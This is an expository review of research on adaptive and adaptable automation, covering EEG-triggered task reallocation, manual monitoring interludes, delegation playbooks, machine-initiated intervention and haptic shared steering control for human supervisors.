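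When lapses are uncommon, even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a supervisor is disengaged 5% of the time and a classifier is right 80% of the time in either state. Out of 1,000 readings, 50 come from disengaged moments, and the classifier catches 40 of them. It also reports disengagement in 190 of the 950 readings taken when the supervisor was paying attention, so only 40 of its 230 reports, about 17%, are correct. A loop that acted on each report would hand work back at nearly arbitrary times, much like the random schedule that Prinzel and colleagues used as a control. This might still give the supervisor useful practice, but a simple timer could provide the same practice without requiring the supervisor to wear electrodes.

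A classifier's errors are often not independent, because a person whose normal brain activity resembles the pattern it labels as boredom will produce the same error repeatedly. Requiring several detections of boredom in a row therefore removes fewer false ones than it would if the errors were independent.

Few researchers have measured how such errors affect a working adaptive system. Das and colleagues found that seven of 75 studies tested a real-time adaptive system with people in it. In one from 2025, eight licensed pilots flew in a virtual cockpit while a system estimated their workload from blood oxygen in the brain and used a language model to choose visual, spoken or written cues. The pilots spent longer at the intended workload and completed tasks better than in the baseline conditions. In a 2017 study of drivers, an EEG loop that reallocated tasks kept workload near a moderate level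 but improved performance only modestly, so controlling the measured state does not guarantee much better performance.

### Overload and underload

Most of these loops exist to relieve overload. Rouse's conditions concern people who have too much to do, and Parasuraman and others argued in 1992 for automating a task only when its demands exceed what the operator can manage. If manual work is the default, this rule also limits disengagement, because the person does the task the rest of the time. In most modern plants and aircraft, however, the automation is already running, so an overload loop is not triggered during a quiet night, however little attention the supervisor is paying.

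A loop meant to treat disengagement must respond to underload by giving the operator something to do. The NASA loop can do this under negative feedback, because it makes the task manual when engagement is low. It also automates the task when engagement is high, which makes sense only if high engagement means strain. The engagement index may not show whether it does. *A Bio-Cybernetic System for Adaptive Automation* reports that the same EEG loop was sensitive to increases in task load, so a high reading could come from an operator who is comfortably absorbed or from one who is struggling. Automating the task would help the struggling operator but might start to disengage the absorbed one.

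The experiments provide little evidence about long, quiet supervision. Prinzel and colleagues found better tracking in people who were repeatedly given a tracking task, but this does not show that someone watching a reliable system for hours will follow it better or notice when it fails. A fair test would need long sessions with little to do and a yoked group that received the same amount of manual work at times unrelated to its own state.

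Unlike an overload loop, an underload loop may hand control to someone unfit to take it, because a low reading may come from exhaustion or sleep as well as boredom. The loop should first prompt the operator for a simple response and keep the automation running until the operator answers. It also needs a task that it can safely return. Tracking a marker is easy to hand over, but a reactor start-up or an aircraft's descent has points when a change of control would be hazardous, and these may come when the supervisor is least attentive.

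## Whether taking a task back improves monitoring

Most adaptive loops try to keep a person's workload steady. Supervisors also have to notice when the automation fails, and someone who has just done a job by hand might watch the machine more closely once it takes over again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three tasks:

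- tracking a drifting marker, as in the NASA experiments;
- fuel management, in which the participant switches pumps on and off to keep the tanks at the right levels;
- engine monitoring, in which someone has to notice abnormal readings on dials for the temperature and pressure of two engines.

Participants always did the tracking and fuel management by hand. A computer monitored the engines, but the researchers had programmed it to miss some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those.

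The experiment consisted of three 30-minute sessions, with nine ten-minute blocks in total. The computer monitored the engines for the first four blocks. In the fifth, everyone in the "model-based" group took over the monitoring, while people in the "performance-based" group took over only if they had caught too few of the computer's failures so far. The computer monitored the engines for both groups during the last four blocks, and for the control group throughout.

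All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual block, both adaptive groups caught significantly more than before. A conference paper in Morrison's (1993) U.S. Navy collection, *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, appears to describe the same experiment, with 18 participants who were not pilots. In that paper, detection averaged about 35% before the manual block and about 62% after it. According to a companion paper in the collection, the adaptive groups caught about 60% of failures in the first block after the manual one, and the control group caught about 30%. The advantage shrank over the remaining blocks, and the researchers followed it for only 40 minutes.

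In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, participants caught over 75% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring themselves, but only about 32% of those the computer missed. The ten-minute interlude therefore seems to have reversed roughly two thirds of that drop, at least for a while.

O'Hara and Higgins's review puts the improvement at approximately 66%. The 1993 figures show a gain of 27 percentage points from a starting point of 35%, a relative increase of about 77%, so 66% is at best a rough relative figure. It cannot mean percentage points, because 35 plus 66 is more than 100. O'Hara and Higgins also reverse the rule for the performance-based group. They say participants gave the task back to the computer only if they did it badly by hand, whereas in the experiment participants received the task if they had been monitoring the computer badly.

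### An interlude more than an adaptation

The researchers called the first group "model-based" because its manual block came at a set time, by which a model of human performance predicted that monitoring would be poor. In the performance-based group, the computer checked individual scores but acted on them only once, at that same time. Both groups improved by about the same amount.

The two groups may also have had nearly the same treatment. In the companion paper, the passing mark is 57% of failures detected. Average detection was around 35%, so most people in the performance-based group would have fallen short and received the manual block. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a spell of manual work helps, but weak evidence that measuring the operator in real time does. O'Hara and Higgins count it as evidence for adaptive automation, even though their definition excludes changes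 made on a fixed schedule.

It is also unclear why the interlude worked. Ten minutes of manual monitoring gives people practice at scanning the dials, shows them how often engines malfunction, and breaks up a long, monotonous session. The control group had no break. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, participants never took the task back, but they caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it stayed high or low. Some of the interlude's benefit may therefore come from interrupting a constant pattern. A better test would add one group that rests for ten minutes and another that sees examples of the failures it has missed.

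Other studies have changed the division of work on a schedule, with broadly encouraging results. Kaber and Endsley, in work that O'Hara and Higgins date to 2003, gave students targets to eliminate and a second display to monitor, and varied the level of automation at planned times. The level of automation largely determined how well students handled the targets and how aware they were of the situation. Changing the level during the task mainly affected their workload and performance on the second display. This suggests that a better schedule cannot make up for a poor choice of level.

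McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman (2005) gave participants in a simulated battle organised information in some segments and a recommended decision in others. Participants decided more accurately with the recommendations if they had just worked through a segment with information alone. As with the engine task, doing more of the work seems to have improved how people used the automation afterwards. Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) varied how much of a simulated reactor shutdown was fully automatic. More time under full automation led to better task performance and lower workload, but poorer situation awareness.

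### Pilots, repeated interludes and a failed replication

Experienced pilots also monitored worse under automation, though their performance dropped less. They detected about 70% of malfunctions when doing the task by hand, and about 55% of those the computer missed when the task was automated. In the 1993 account, pilots who took back the engine task for ten minutes caught more failures afterward than pilots who did not.

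The same laboratory then tried two manual blocks in a two-hour experiment, with only 20 minutes of automation between them. Overall detection under automation was significantly better after the first manual block than before it. The researchers suggested that repeated manual blocks could sustain the benefit over prolonged periods, and that a designer could set their frequency to achieve a chosen level of monitoring. Two blocks are limited evidence for this, since people might start to treat the blocks as routine after many repetitions.

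Keeping up the benefit could also require a lot of manual work. If, for illustration, the laboratory's percentages applied to an eight-hour shift and the benefit lasted exactly 40 minutes, one ten-minute manual interlude would raise the average chance of catching a failure over the shift from 35% to about 38%. An interlude in every 50 minutes would raise it to about 65%, but the operator would then spend a fifth of the shift doing the automated job by hand.

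O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with its failures. Bailey and colleagues, whose EEG loop performed no better than a yoked schedule, had earlier asked students to detect failures of an automated monitoring system while control of a tracking task switched between the students and the computer. The students never took back the monitoring task, however, and taking a task back may help only if it is the one people are neglecting.

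A later attempt to repeat the original result, with sixty participants, found no significant effect. Participants used an older or newer version of the same set of flight tasks, and the experimental groups took the monitoring task back for a period halfway through. This result cannot rule out a modest benefit, but it is substantial evidence when compared with experiments whose groups were as small as those in the 1993 account. The claim that a manual interlude improves monitoring is therefore promising but has not yet been reliably replicated.

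### Supervising unmanned vehicles

Experiments with unmanned vehicles test adaptive automation more closely because they used real triggers. They include *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), Cosenzo and others (2010), and de Visser and Parasuraman (2011). All three compared adaptive automation with both manual work and static automation, which avoids the worst comparison problem in this field.

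| Experiment | When the aid came on | Adaptive compared with static automation |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 2009 | The operator noticed too few changes on a map | More changes noticed and lower workload; situation awareness no better |
| Cosenzo and others, 2010 | Many targets were on the display | Better threat detection as the load rose or fell; no difference in change detection, situation awareness or workload |
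| De Visser and Parasuraman, 2011 | The operator had many vehicles to control | No difference in detection; better situation awareness, workload, trust and self-confidence |

Adaptive automation did at least as well as static automation on each of these measures, but the measures that improved varied between experiments. Change detection improved in 2009 but not in 2010, and situation awareness improved only in 2011. Cosenzo and others thought workload might not have differed because their task was demanding even in its easy periods. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since each experiment had several measures.

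In Cosenzo's experiment, the adaptive aid switched off when the number of targets fell, and participants again did the work themselves. They then detected threats better than either people who had kept the aid or people who had worked manually throughout. The aid may have left them less tired for the manual period, or the change may have renewed their attention.

A less favourable follow-up by Reinerman-Jones and others (2011) tested whether automation works better when its level matches the demands of the task. Higher levels of automation helped whether or not participants were busy. The switching involved in adaptive automation made performance worse when they were busy, which is when adaptive automation is meant to help most.

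These experiments also measured something different from the engine study. Participants mainly looked for enemy targets and changes on a map, and an aid can help with both by taking over other work. They could still be checking the aid less often. To test this, researchers would have to make the aid miss or mislabel targets after a long period of good performance and count the errors each group caught.

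### The cost of changing hands

Every change of control interrupts the operator. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) studied this with Tetris, in which players rotate falling blocks to fit them together. The automation showed where the current block would land. It switched on or off at planned times in some trials and stayed the same in others. Switching in either direction disrupted players' mental rotation of the blocks. In the hardest games, players did better when the automation switched on than when it switched off. In the easiest games, they did better when it switched off.

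The players gained or lost a small visual aid, which is much less of a change than taking over an aircraft. O'Hara and Higgins point out that a scheduled switch may also come at a bad moment, whereas a well-chosen trigger might delay it. The experiment therefore shows that changes can be disruptive, but not how much disruption a good adaptive system would cause.

Taking a task back seems to disrupt performance less when the periods are longer. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) had 24 people do the three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten, then by hand again for ten. Participants did better on the other tasks while one was automated, by 0.27 to 0.49 standard deviations. When they took the task back, they did no worse than in the first manual block, and on average slightly better.

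In a later experiment in Morrison's collection, the computer took over tracking for only two minutes at a time, with three to ten switches per 20-minute session. Performance on all the tasks fell as the number of switches rose. The analysis was preliminary, and participants chose the switches themselves in half the sessions, so people who were already struggling may have switched more often. Still, the two experiments together suggest that ten minutes of manual work every hour is easier to tolerate than frequent brief changes.

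Whether a change in automation is worthwhile also depends on the kind of help it provides. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, tested this with students who drove a simulated ground vehicle while looking for threats and for changes on a map. Adaptive help led to better performance than static help when the automation supported the kind of mental work causing the difficulty. When it supported another kind, it helped much less and sometimes increased workload. For example, a student struggling to spot changes on a map would gain little if the computer took over the steering, and would still have to notice that it had.

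Returning a task to a disengaged supervisor takes some of their attention at the moment of the change, and the benefit comes afterwards. Taylor recommended a slight delay before each change, which guards against chattering (rapid switching back and forth). A monitoring interlude can usually wait a few minutes, so the system could also delay it until a quiet moment.

### The missing comparison group

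Many experiments seem to favour adaptive automation because they compare it only with manual work. Itoh and Inagaki (2014), for example, tested three systems to stop drivers from steering into a neighbouring car. The first gave an alert, the second made the steering wheel stiffer, and the third, which was the most effective, took over the steering. But all three responded to the driver's actions, and the only comparison was with unsupported driving, so the experiment could not show whether a fixed form of support would have worked as well.

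Some studies compare an adaptive system with a static one, but the two also differ in other ways. Dijksterhuis and others (2012) found that drivers kept to their lane better with an adaptive system, which alerted them when they drifted, than with a static one, which showed the car's position on a display. Alerts attract attention and a display may not, so the result could have had nothing to do with adaptation.

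Even with matching displays and alerts, comparing an adaptive aid with automation that is always on can be misleading. Participants with the adaptive aid have less automation in total as well as a changing amount, and the smaller amount alone might explain why they stay more aware. This applies to the 2011 vehicle experiment, in which the adaptive aid worked only when there were many vehicles, and to the engine experiment, in which the adaptive groups did ten more minutes of manual monitoring than the control group. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants better monitoring, because extra manual work was the treatment, but it means the engine experiment gives no reason to buy a sophisticated trigger.

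### The 2025 meta-analysis

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) is the most recent attempt to combine the evidence. Johnson searched for studies published since 2000, which excluded the 1996 engine experiment. The search returned 280 records, of which she read about 50 in full and kept 35. All 35 compared adaptive automation with static automation or manual work.

Johnson reports the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. She coded the results so that positive values favour adaptive automation:

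| Outcome | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, with no limits stated |

A *g* of 0.30 is a small effect. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would do better than a randomly chosen person without it about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At the lower end of the interval, the figure would be about 51%.

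Even 0.30 is hard to interpret as evidence about supervisory disengagement. The safety category combines situation awareness with detecting critical events and recovering from failures, so there is no separate estimate of whether people notice that the automation has failed. The comparison groups also vary, and if many of the 35 studies had only a manual group, the averages would partly measure the benefit of having any automation. Johnson also includes systems in which the operator chooses the level of automation, which is a different remedy.

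The reporting gives further reasons for caution. Johnson does not list the 35 studies or state how many contributed to each average. She says she calculated how much the results varied between studies, but gives no values. All three stated intervals are exactly 0.50 wide, which would be a surprising coincidence if they came from different sets of studies. She concludes that triggers based on the operator's state produced the strongest gains and performance triggers the weakest, but gives no effect sizes for either. She later calls for open data so that researchers can test such differences. Some links in her reference list carry a ChatGPT tag, which does not show that any result is wrong but is another reason to want the list of studies.

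*Adapting to the human*, a systematic review by Hauptman, Flathmann and McNeese (2024), covered one decade and kept 60 of 245 articles, classifying their triggers, types of change and measured outcomes. Its purpose was broader than Johnson's, so there is no reason to expect it to include the same studies, but nobody can check how far the two overlap without Johnson's list. Her averages are best taken as a rough indication that published studies tend to favour adaptive automation, especially on workload, and they should carry little weight in a decision about monitoring.

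### Does the complacency move elsewhere?

In the engine experiment, participants monitored better in the automated blocks after a manual interlude, so the benefit outlasted the manual work. But the improvement then faded, and according to Morrison the decline was about as fast as in the first automated period. This suggests that an interlude only delays complacency.

People could instead neglect other tasks. If they become complacent because several tasks compete for their attention, monitoring the engines more closely has to take some attention from tracking or fuel management. The 1993 account gives no tracking or fuel scores for the interlude experiment, so performance on those tasks may have worsened as detection improved. In an aircraft, that could do more harm than good if the neglected task were flying.

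Supervisors might also become complacent about the system that reallocates the tasks. An operator who learns that the computer returns the engine task whenever monitoring gets poor may reasonably take the absence of a handover as a sign that all is well, and check the engines even less. If the trigger then fails, the operator gets neither the manual work nor the warning that it was due. Johnson raises a similar concern that users may trust an adaptive system to catch everything. In the 2011 vehicle experiment, participants rated the automation as slightly more trustworthy when it was adaptive. Higher trust does not establish complacency, but it is a reason to test for it.

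None of these experiments made the reallocating system fail. A suitable test would first give people several hours with a system that reliably returned the task when their monitoring declined. The system would then stop doing so without warning, and researchers would compare how many engine malfunctions these people caught with how many were caught by people who had used only static automation. If the adaptive group caught fewer, its complacency would have shifted to the trigger that returns the task. The engine experiment could not reveal this, because its participants had at most one handover and little chance to come to depend on another. A fixed timer would be easier to supervise than a trigger based on performance or EEG, since an operator can see from a clock that a manual period is overdue.

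## Letting the operator choose the level of automation

In adaptable automation, the operator decides when the division of work changes. Taylor gives the aircraft autopilot as an example, since pilots can adjust how much it does at any time. Operators who change the mode themselves know that it has changed, but they often don't know when a computer changes it. Operators may also accept the arrangement more readily. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that people who value their manual skill may refuse to let a computer decide when they can use it. But with adaptable automation, the operator must notice that a change is needed, and a disengaged supervisor may not notice.

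### Delegation by playbook

The simplest adaptable system is a switch with a few settings. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman proposed letting operators delegate to automation much as a manager delegates to staff. They based the idea on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know roughly what it involves and work out the details. For this to work with a machine, the operator and the software need a shared model of the work, arranged from whole missions down to single manoeuvres, so that the operator can give an order at any level.

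Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a prototype for planning the missions of unmanned combat aircraft. Suppose a mission leader wants to stop an enemy from using an airfield:

1. The leader picks "Airfield Denial" from three types of mission. The software already knows that this involves flying in, attacking and flying out, and that it may also require an attack on air defences.
2. On a map, the leader marks four places that the plan must include: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
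3. The leader chooses the aircraft or leaves that to the software.
4. The leader adds any details that matter, such as flying in formation or a limit on altitude during take-off.
5. The leader presses "Finish Plan". A planning program fills in everything else, or reports that no plan can work, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board.

The fourth step is optional, and Miller reports that as few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The prototype accepted only two kinds of order, plans to follow and things the plan must include. Miller also wanted supervisors to be able to state only a goal, forbid something such as flying through a certain valley, or rank their priorities in advance for situations nobody can foresee.

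Calling a play requires some thought about the mission, so the operator starts with an idea of what should happen. The more the operator specifies, the more detailed that idea is. A leader who made five selections knows the target and the meeting points but would have to study the finished plan to learn the route. The prototype was a tool for planning on the ground before a flight, and even a leader who specified every waypoint could stop paying attention three hours into the mission.

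### How much authority to hand over

The operator also has to decide how freely the machine may act. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes seven grades of authority. The lowest is none, which means that the supervisor has not delegated the task at all. The other six are:

| Authority | What the machine does | What the supervisor can still do |
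|---|---|---|
| Full | Plans and acts without reporting | Nothing until the task is over |
| Inform | Plans, acts and reports | Read the report, but not stop the action |
| Override | Plans, reports and acts unless stopped | Step in at any point |
| Approval | Plans, then waits | Approve or reject the plan |
| Recommend | Suggests plans | Choose a plan and who carries it out |
| Monitor | Comments on the supervisor's plan | Plan and act as usual |

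The level of automation can differ between parts of one job. In Miller's example, an unmanned aircraft has to photograph a target. The supervisor might require the machine to get approval for the choice of aircraft and the take-off, let it fly to the target on its own, and allow it only to make recommendations about the photograph. A supervisor can also limit the machine's resources. Miller compares this to letting one assistant spend $5,000 on travel without asking, while another must ask about anything over $100.

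These grades put different demands on a supervisor's attention. Under "approval", an inattentive supervisor holds up the work, so someone will probably notice. Under "override", the work continues as if the supervisor had checked the plan and found nothing wrong. The supervisor has more formal control than under "inform", but can use it only if they are watching and have time to step in.

### What choosing costs

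Miller and Parasuraman argue that workload, unpredictability and competence trade off against each other. Competence here means how well the person and machine together cope with a range of situations. To cope with more situations, either the operator must direct the machine in more detail, which adds workload, or the machine must make more decisions, which makes it less predictable. A simple thermostat is predictable and takes almost no effort to use, but it only controls temperature.

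Adaptive automation sets the level of automation itself, which saves the operator work but makes the system somewhat unpredictable. Adaptable automation is more predictable because the operator sets the level, but this adds work. Miller and Parasuraman think the extra work can be worthwhile because it keeps operators aware of what the machine is doing, and a playbook lets them decide how much of it to take on. An operator with ten minutes to spare can specify a route, while one under fire can call the play and leave the rest to the machine.

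The argument is plausible and fits the generation effect, in which people remember actions better when they worked them out themselves. But it assumes that the operator's effort goes into understanding the task. If the effort goes into working the menus instead, workload rises and awareness may not improve.

In 2010, Shaw and others tested delegation with people controlling three simulated drones. Some participants could call high-level plays, some had only lower levels of delegation, and all faced an unexpected event that the plays did not suit. People did best, and reacted to the event fastest, when they could use the highest-level plays and also return to manual control. This is encouraging, because people with a playbook could easily have kept using a play that no longer fitted. But Miller and Parasuraman were both on the team, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the playbook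 would be valuable.

### Comparisons with adaptive and fixed automation

Bailey and colleagues measured more directly how having to choose affects performance and workload. In the second part of their study, students could press a button to have the computer take over the tracking task for ten seconds. Each had a yoked partner who received the automation at the same times, so the two groups differed only in who had to decide when to use it. The students who decided did worse at fuel management and reported a higher workload. Those who pressed the button most often also tracked worst, though they may have pressed it more because they were already struggling.

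Bailey and colleagues expected their EEG-driven system to outperform the button, but the only significant difference between the two groups was that the students with the button reported a higher workload. The button was a harsh test of adaptable automation because a student who wanted continuous help had to press it six times a minute, whereas a pilot can engage an autopilot once and leave it on for hours.

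Other experiments had mixed results. In 2012 Kidwell and others had participants supervise several simulated vehicles, either setting the level of automation themselves or having the system set it according to their performance. Workload was again higher when participants set the level, but they also noticed more changes and were more confident in their decisions. In the same year Sauer and others used a simulated process plant to compare adaptable automation with two adaptive versions, one triggered by events and the other by the operator's performance. No version clearly led to better performance. Operators who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those with the performance trigger reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

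Choosing the level of automation does not always feel like more work to operators than having a computer choose it. The difference may depend on how often they have to decide and on whether they feel the computer is grading them.

Gloria Calhoun, a U.S. Air Force researcher who had worked on the Kidwell experiment, argued in 2022 that adaptable rather than adaptive automation should lead research on how people and machines work together. The experiments modestly support her position on operators' confidence and active involvement, but offer little support on overall performance. The more important advantage may be practical, because an adaptable system doesn't have to infer the operator's mental state and so avoids the false detections of a physiological trigger.

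It is harder for adaptable automation to outperform good fixed automation. In 2013 Sauer and others compared adaptable automation with low, medium and high fixed levels. Operators who chose their own level diagnosed faults better and with less effort than those with the low or medium level, but the study did not report these advantages over the high level.

*Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) also found little benefit from choice. Students had to pick out lines and tones that lasted slightly less time than the others, with help from a computer that was right 90% of the time. In one experiment, 36 students could change the level of help whenever they liked. In another, 32 had a fixed level. Half of these answered first and then saw the computer's answer, while the other half saw it first and had three seconds to veto it.

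Thropp and colleagues scored the students with *d*′, which measures how well someone tells targets from non-targets and is zero for guessing. Students with a fixed level generally scored higher than students with a choice. But the researchers did not assign students at random between the two experiments. The averages also probably exaggerate the difference, because those for students with a choice include answers made before seeing the computer's, while those for students with a fixed level count only final answers.

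The scores within the second experiment are more informative. Students who could only veto the computer averaged a *d*′ of 2.27, against 1.77 for those who answered first. A computer that is right about 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets has a *d*′ of about 2.56, so the students with a veto would on average have scored higher if they had never used it. In a task like this, anyone who chooses less automation is likely to score worse, even if it keeps them more alert. The experiment therefore shows that people do not reliably choose the level that gives the best routine score, but not which level best prepares them for a failure.

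Operators may also gain little from choosing how much information the automation shows about itself. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that more transparency helped people use the automation accurately, but that letting them choose the amount was no better than fixing it.

### Will the person who needs a change ask for it?

Critics of adaptable automation object that the operators who most need a different setting are the least likely to select it, because overloaded operators have no time to change the setting and disengaged ones see no reason to. The evidence for overloaded operators differs from the evidence for disengaged ones.

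In the laboratory, overloaded people do choose more automation. Thropp and colleagues' students spent 41% of their time at the highest level they could select when they had to judge both lines and tones, and 30% when they had to judge only one of these. Sauer's operators chose higher levels of automation in loud noise than in quiet. Changing the level was easy in both studies, but using automation can also add work when people are already busy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite the psychologist Earl Wiener's example of a flight computer that pilots have to reprogram in the last minutes of a descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. A playbook could reduce this problem by making common changes very quick.

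The objection is stronger for disengaged supervisors, who would have to take work back. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators overwhelmingly preferred to keep manual control even when they could automate a task. This preference would largely correct disengagement if every supervisor had it, but a supervisor in the sixth hour of a quiet night shift may feel differently from volunteers who have come to a short experiment to do something. A complacent supervisor also believes that the current level of checking is adequate.

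Sauer and Chavaillaz published an experiment in 2017 in which people returned to a simulated plant after eight months away and could choose among six levels of automation. They trusted themselves less and took longer to diagnose faults, yet they chose much the same levels as before and switched between them about as often. Low confidence could have led them to seek more help, or loss of practice could have led them to do more by hand, but neither happened. The study was small, and time away from a plant is not the same as hours of watching one, but the results suggest that people do not automatically adjust their settings when their abilities change.

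Operators can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing in advance. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend software that lets operators specify before a mission when automation should take over a task, as the U.S. Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did for helicopter crews. The same method could return work to people if, for example, an alert supervisor instructed the system at the start of a shift to hand back engine monitoring every hour. The supervisor would still decide how tasks are reallocated, but would not need to be alert when the change happened. No experiment described here tests whether people would set such rules strictly enough, or cancel them when they became inconvenient.

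### When the machine may start the change

Some changes in the level of automation cannot wait for a person to choose them. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan argued in 2012 that a machine should sometimes be able to take authority without being asked. They considered cases in which the human fails to take a needed action, as when a driver does not brake for a stopped car, and cases in which the human takes a wrong action, as when a driver steers into an occupied lane. They used probability theory to examine when a machine's intervention would be justified.

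An operator who doesn't act may have missed the danger or may know that there isn't any. Suppose a machine judges that action is needed in 1,000 cases and is right in 800. Suppose also that attentive operators correctly act or hold back 95% of the time, while inattentive operators never act.

| Share of operators who are inattentive | Cases with no action | Of these, action was needed |
|---|---|---|
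| 20% | 384 | 192 (50%) |
| 80% | 846 | 648 (77%) |

When most operators are attentive, an operator's inaction is evidence that the machine is wrong, and it lowers the chance that action is needed from 80% to 50%. This evidence becomes very weak when most operators are inattentive, so the case for letting the machine step in grows as supervisors become disengaged. Even at 50%, the machine should act if failing to act when necessary would do more harm than acting unnecessarily, as may be true of emergency braking at low speed.

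Designers can let the machine initiate changes without giving it complete authority. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest starting with systems that either ask permission to change the level of automation or announce a change and make it unless the operator objects. They would let a machine act without permission only for specific safety or tactical responses. If the supervisor has stopped paying attention, a system that asks permission does nothing, while one that announces a change goes ahead with it. The second design is therefore better when the machine must take over a task urgently, but not when it would return a task to someone who may be asleep.

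The way the machine intervenes also affects how people respond to it. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of a human crew, such as not interrupting at a bad moment. Johnson reports healthier trust when people can see a change and quickly reverse it, though her meta-analysis gives too little detail to show how much this matters.

Inagaki and Sheridan's proposal addresses the objection about people who do not act, but mainly by preventing the accident. A machine that brakes for an inattentive driver leaves the driver just as inattentive, or possibly more so if the driver comes to rely on it. The machine can also intervene only in dangers it detects, so the supervisor still has to catch the others.

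## Shared control of one task

Adaptive and adaptable automation both pass a task back and forth, so at any moment either the person or the machine is doing it. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, call this traded control. In shared control, the person and the machine work on the same task at the same time. In a car, for example, a motor can turn the steering wheel while the driver's hands are on it. Engineers call this haptic guidance because the driver feels it through touch. The driver keeps steering throughout, so they never have to take over from the machine. Supporters also hope that keeping drivers' hands busy will keep their attention on the road.

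The method suits tasks with one continuous control, such as a wheel, a joystick or a pedal. It has no obvious equivalent for someone who supervises a whole chemical plant or approves written decisions.

### How driver and motor divide the steering

The system first calculates a target steering angle from the car's position and direction. In the simplest design, it then applies a torque, or turning force, in proportion to the gap between that angle and the actual one:

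torque = *K* × (target angle − actual angle)

The wheel behaves as if a spring connected it to the target angle. The gain, *K*, is the spring's stiffness. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) calls it the level of haptic authority. If *K* is 0.2 newton metres per degree, the target is 10° to the right and the wheel is 4° to the right, the motor applies 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 newton metres, which feels roughly like a 600-gram weight hanging from the rim. The driver steers alone when *K* is zero, but when *K* is very high the driver can no longer move the wheel away from the target, and the system becomes ordinary automation.

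Now suppose there is a box in the road that the sensors have missed. The target is straight ahead, but the driver wants to steer 10° to the left. Holding that angle takes 2 newton metres if *K* is 0.2, and 6 if it is 0.6. The driver's arms also act like a spring, and tensing the muscles makes them stiffer. If *H* is the stiffness of the arms, and friction and the wheel's own centring force are ignored, the wheel settles at a weighted average:

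actual angle = (*K* × target angle + *H* × driver's intended angle) ÷ (*K* + *H*)

| Guidance (*K*) | Driver's arms (*H*) | Where the wheel settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 (firm) | 7.5° left |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (firm) | 5° left |
| 0.2 | 0.05 (relaxed) | 2° left |
| 0.2 | 0 (hands off) | Straight ahead |

These numbers are invented, but they show how authority can shift without a switch or a message. A driver who relaxes gives the machine more of the steering, whether on purpose or because they were daydreaming.

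The automation's steering sometimes conflicts with the driver's. Abbink and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which a motorised steering wheel improved path following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%. But when drivers had to steer around objects, they worked harder and hit more of them than without help. A weaker spring reduces such conflicts but also gives less support. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, note that designers usually keep the stiffness constant.

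Abbink's laboratory at Delft University of Technology tried varying the stiffness of the steering wheel. One of its systems stiffened the wheel as the car neared the edge of the lane. Another, for emergencies, made the wheel less stiff around the angle that led straight into an obstacle. This made it easier to steer away, and the driver still chose which side to pass on. In a simulator, drivers with this system crashed less often than unaided drivers and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner.

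### The argument for constant contact

Abbink and colleagues start from four guidelines for automation. People should remain in control but be able to feel or start gradual shifts of authority. They should get continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits are. They should interact with it continuously. They should perform better or have less work because of it. Abbink and colleagues argue that forces on a steering wheel can meet all four guidelines, as long as the motor is never stronger than the driver.

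The argument for shared control is strongest on feedback. Bainbridge warned that good automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. When a driver and a motor steer together, the driver can, at least in principle, feel the motor compensating for a crosswind or a soft tyre. The driver can also overrule the motor by pushing harder, without first finding a button or working out which mode the car is in.

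Abbink and colleagues noted that most experiments compared haptic guidance with manual control, which shows that guidance is useful but not that sharing control is better than trading it. They added that researchers tended to assume the guidance was always right. They expected continuous forces to make it easier to keep up skills, maintain situation awareness and catch errors, but said that nobody had proved this. Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou had argued in 2011 that continuous guidance might interfere with learning how the car responds to the wheel.

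### When the guidance stops

A system that acts only when the car strays might avoid that problem, because the driver does the steering the rest of the time. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, cite an experiment on this that Petermeijer and others published in 2015. Thirty-two people drove a simulator at a fixed 100 km/h along an empty, curving road with a single lane 3.6 metres wide. Each drove for just over seven minutes under each of five conditions:

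- no guidance;
- guidance only when the car was about to be more than half a metre from the centre of the lane;
- the same, except that once the guidance had started, it continued until the car was about to be within 10 centimetres of the centre;
- continuous guidance;
- continuous guidance with twice the gain.

The third condition used two thresholds to prevent rapid switching back and forth. Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without warning just before a curve. Participants knew this could happen, but not when.

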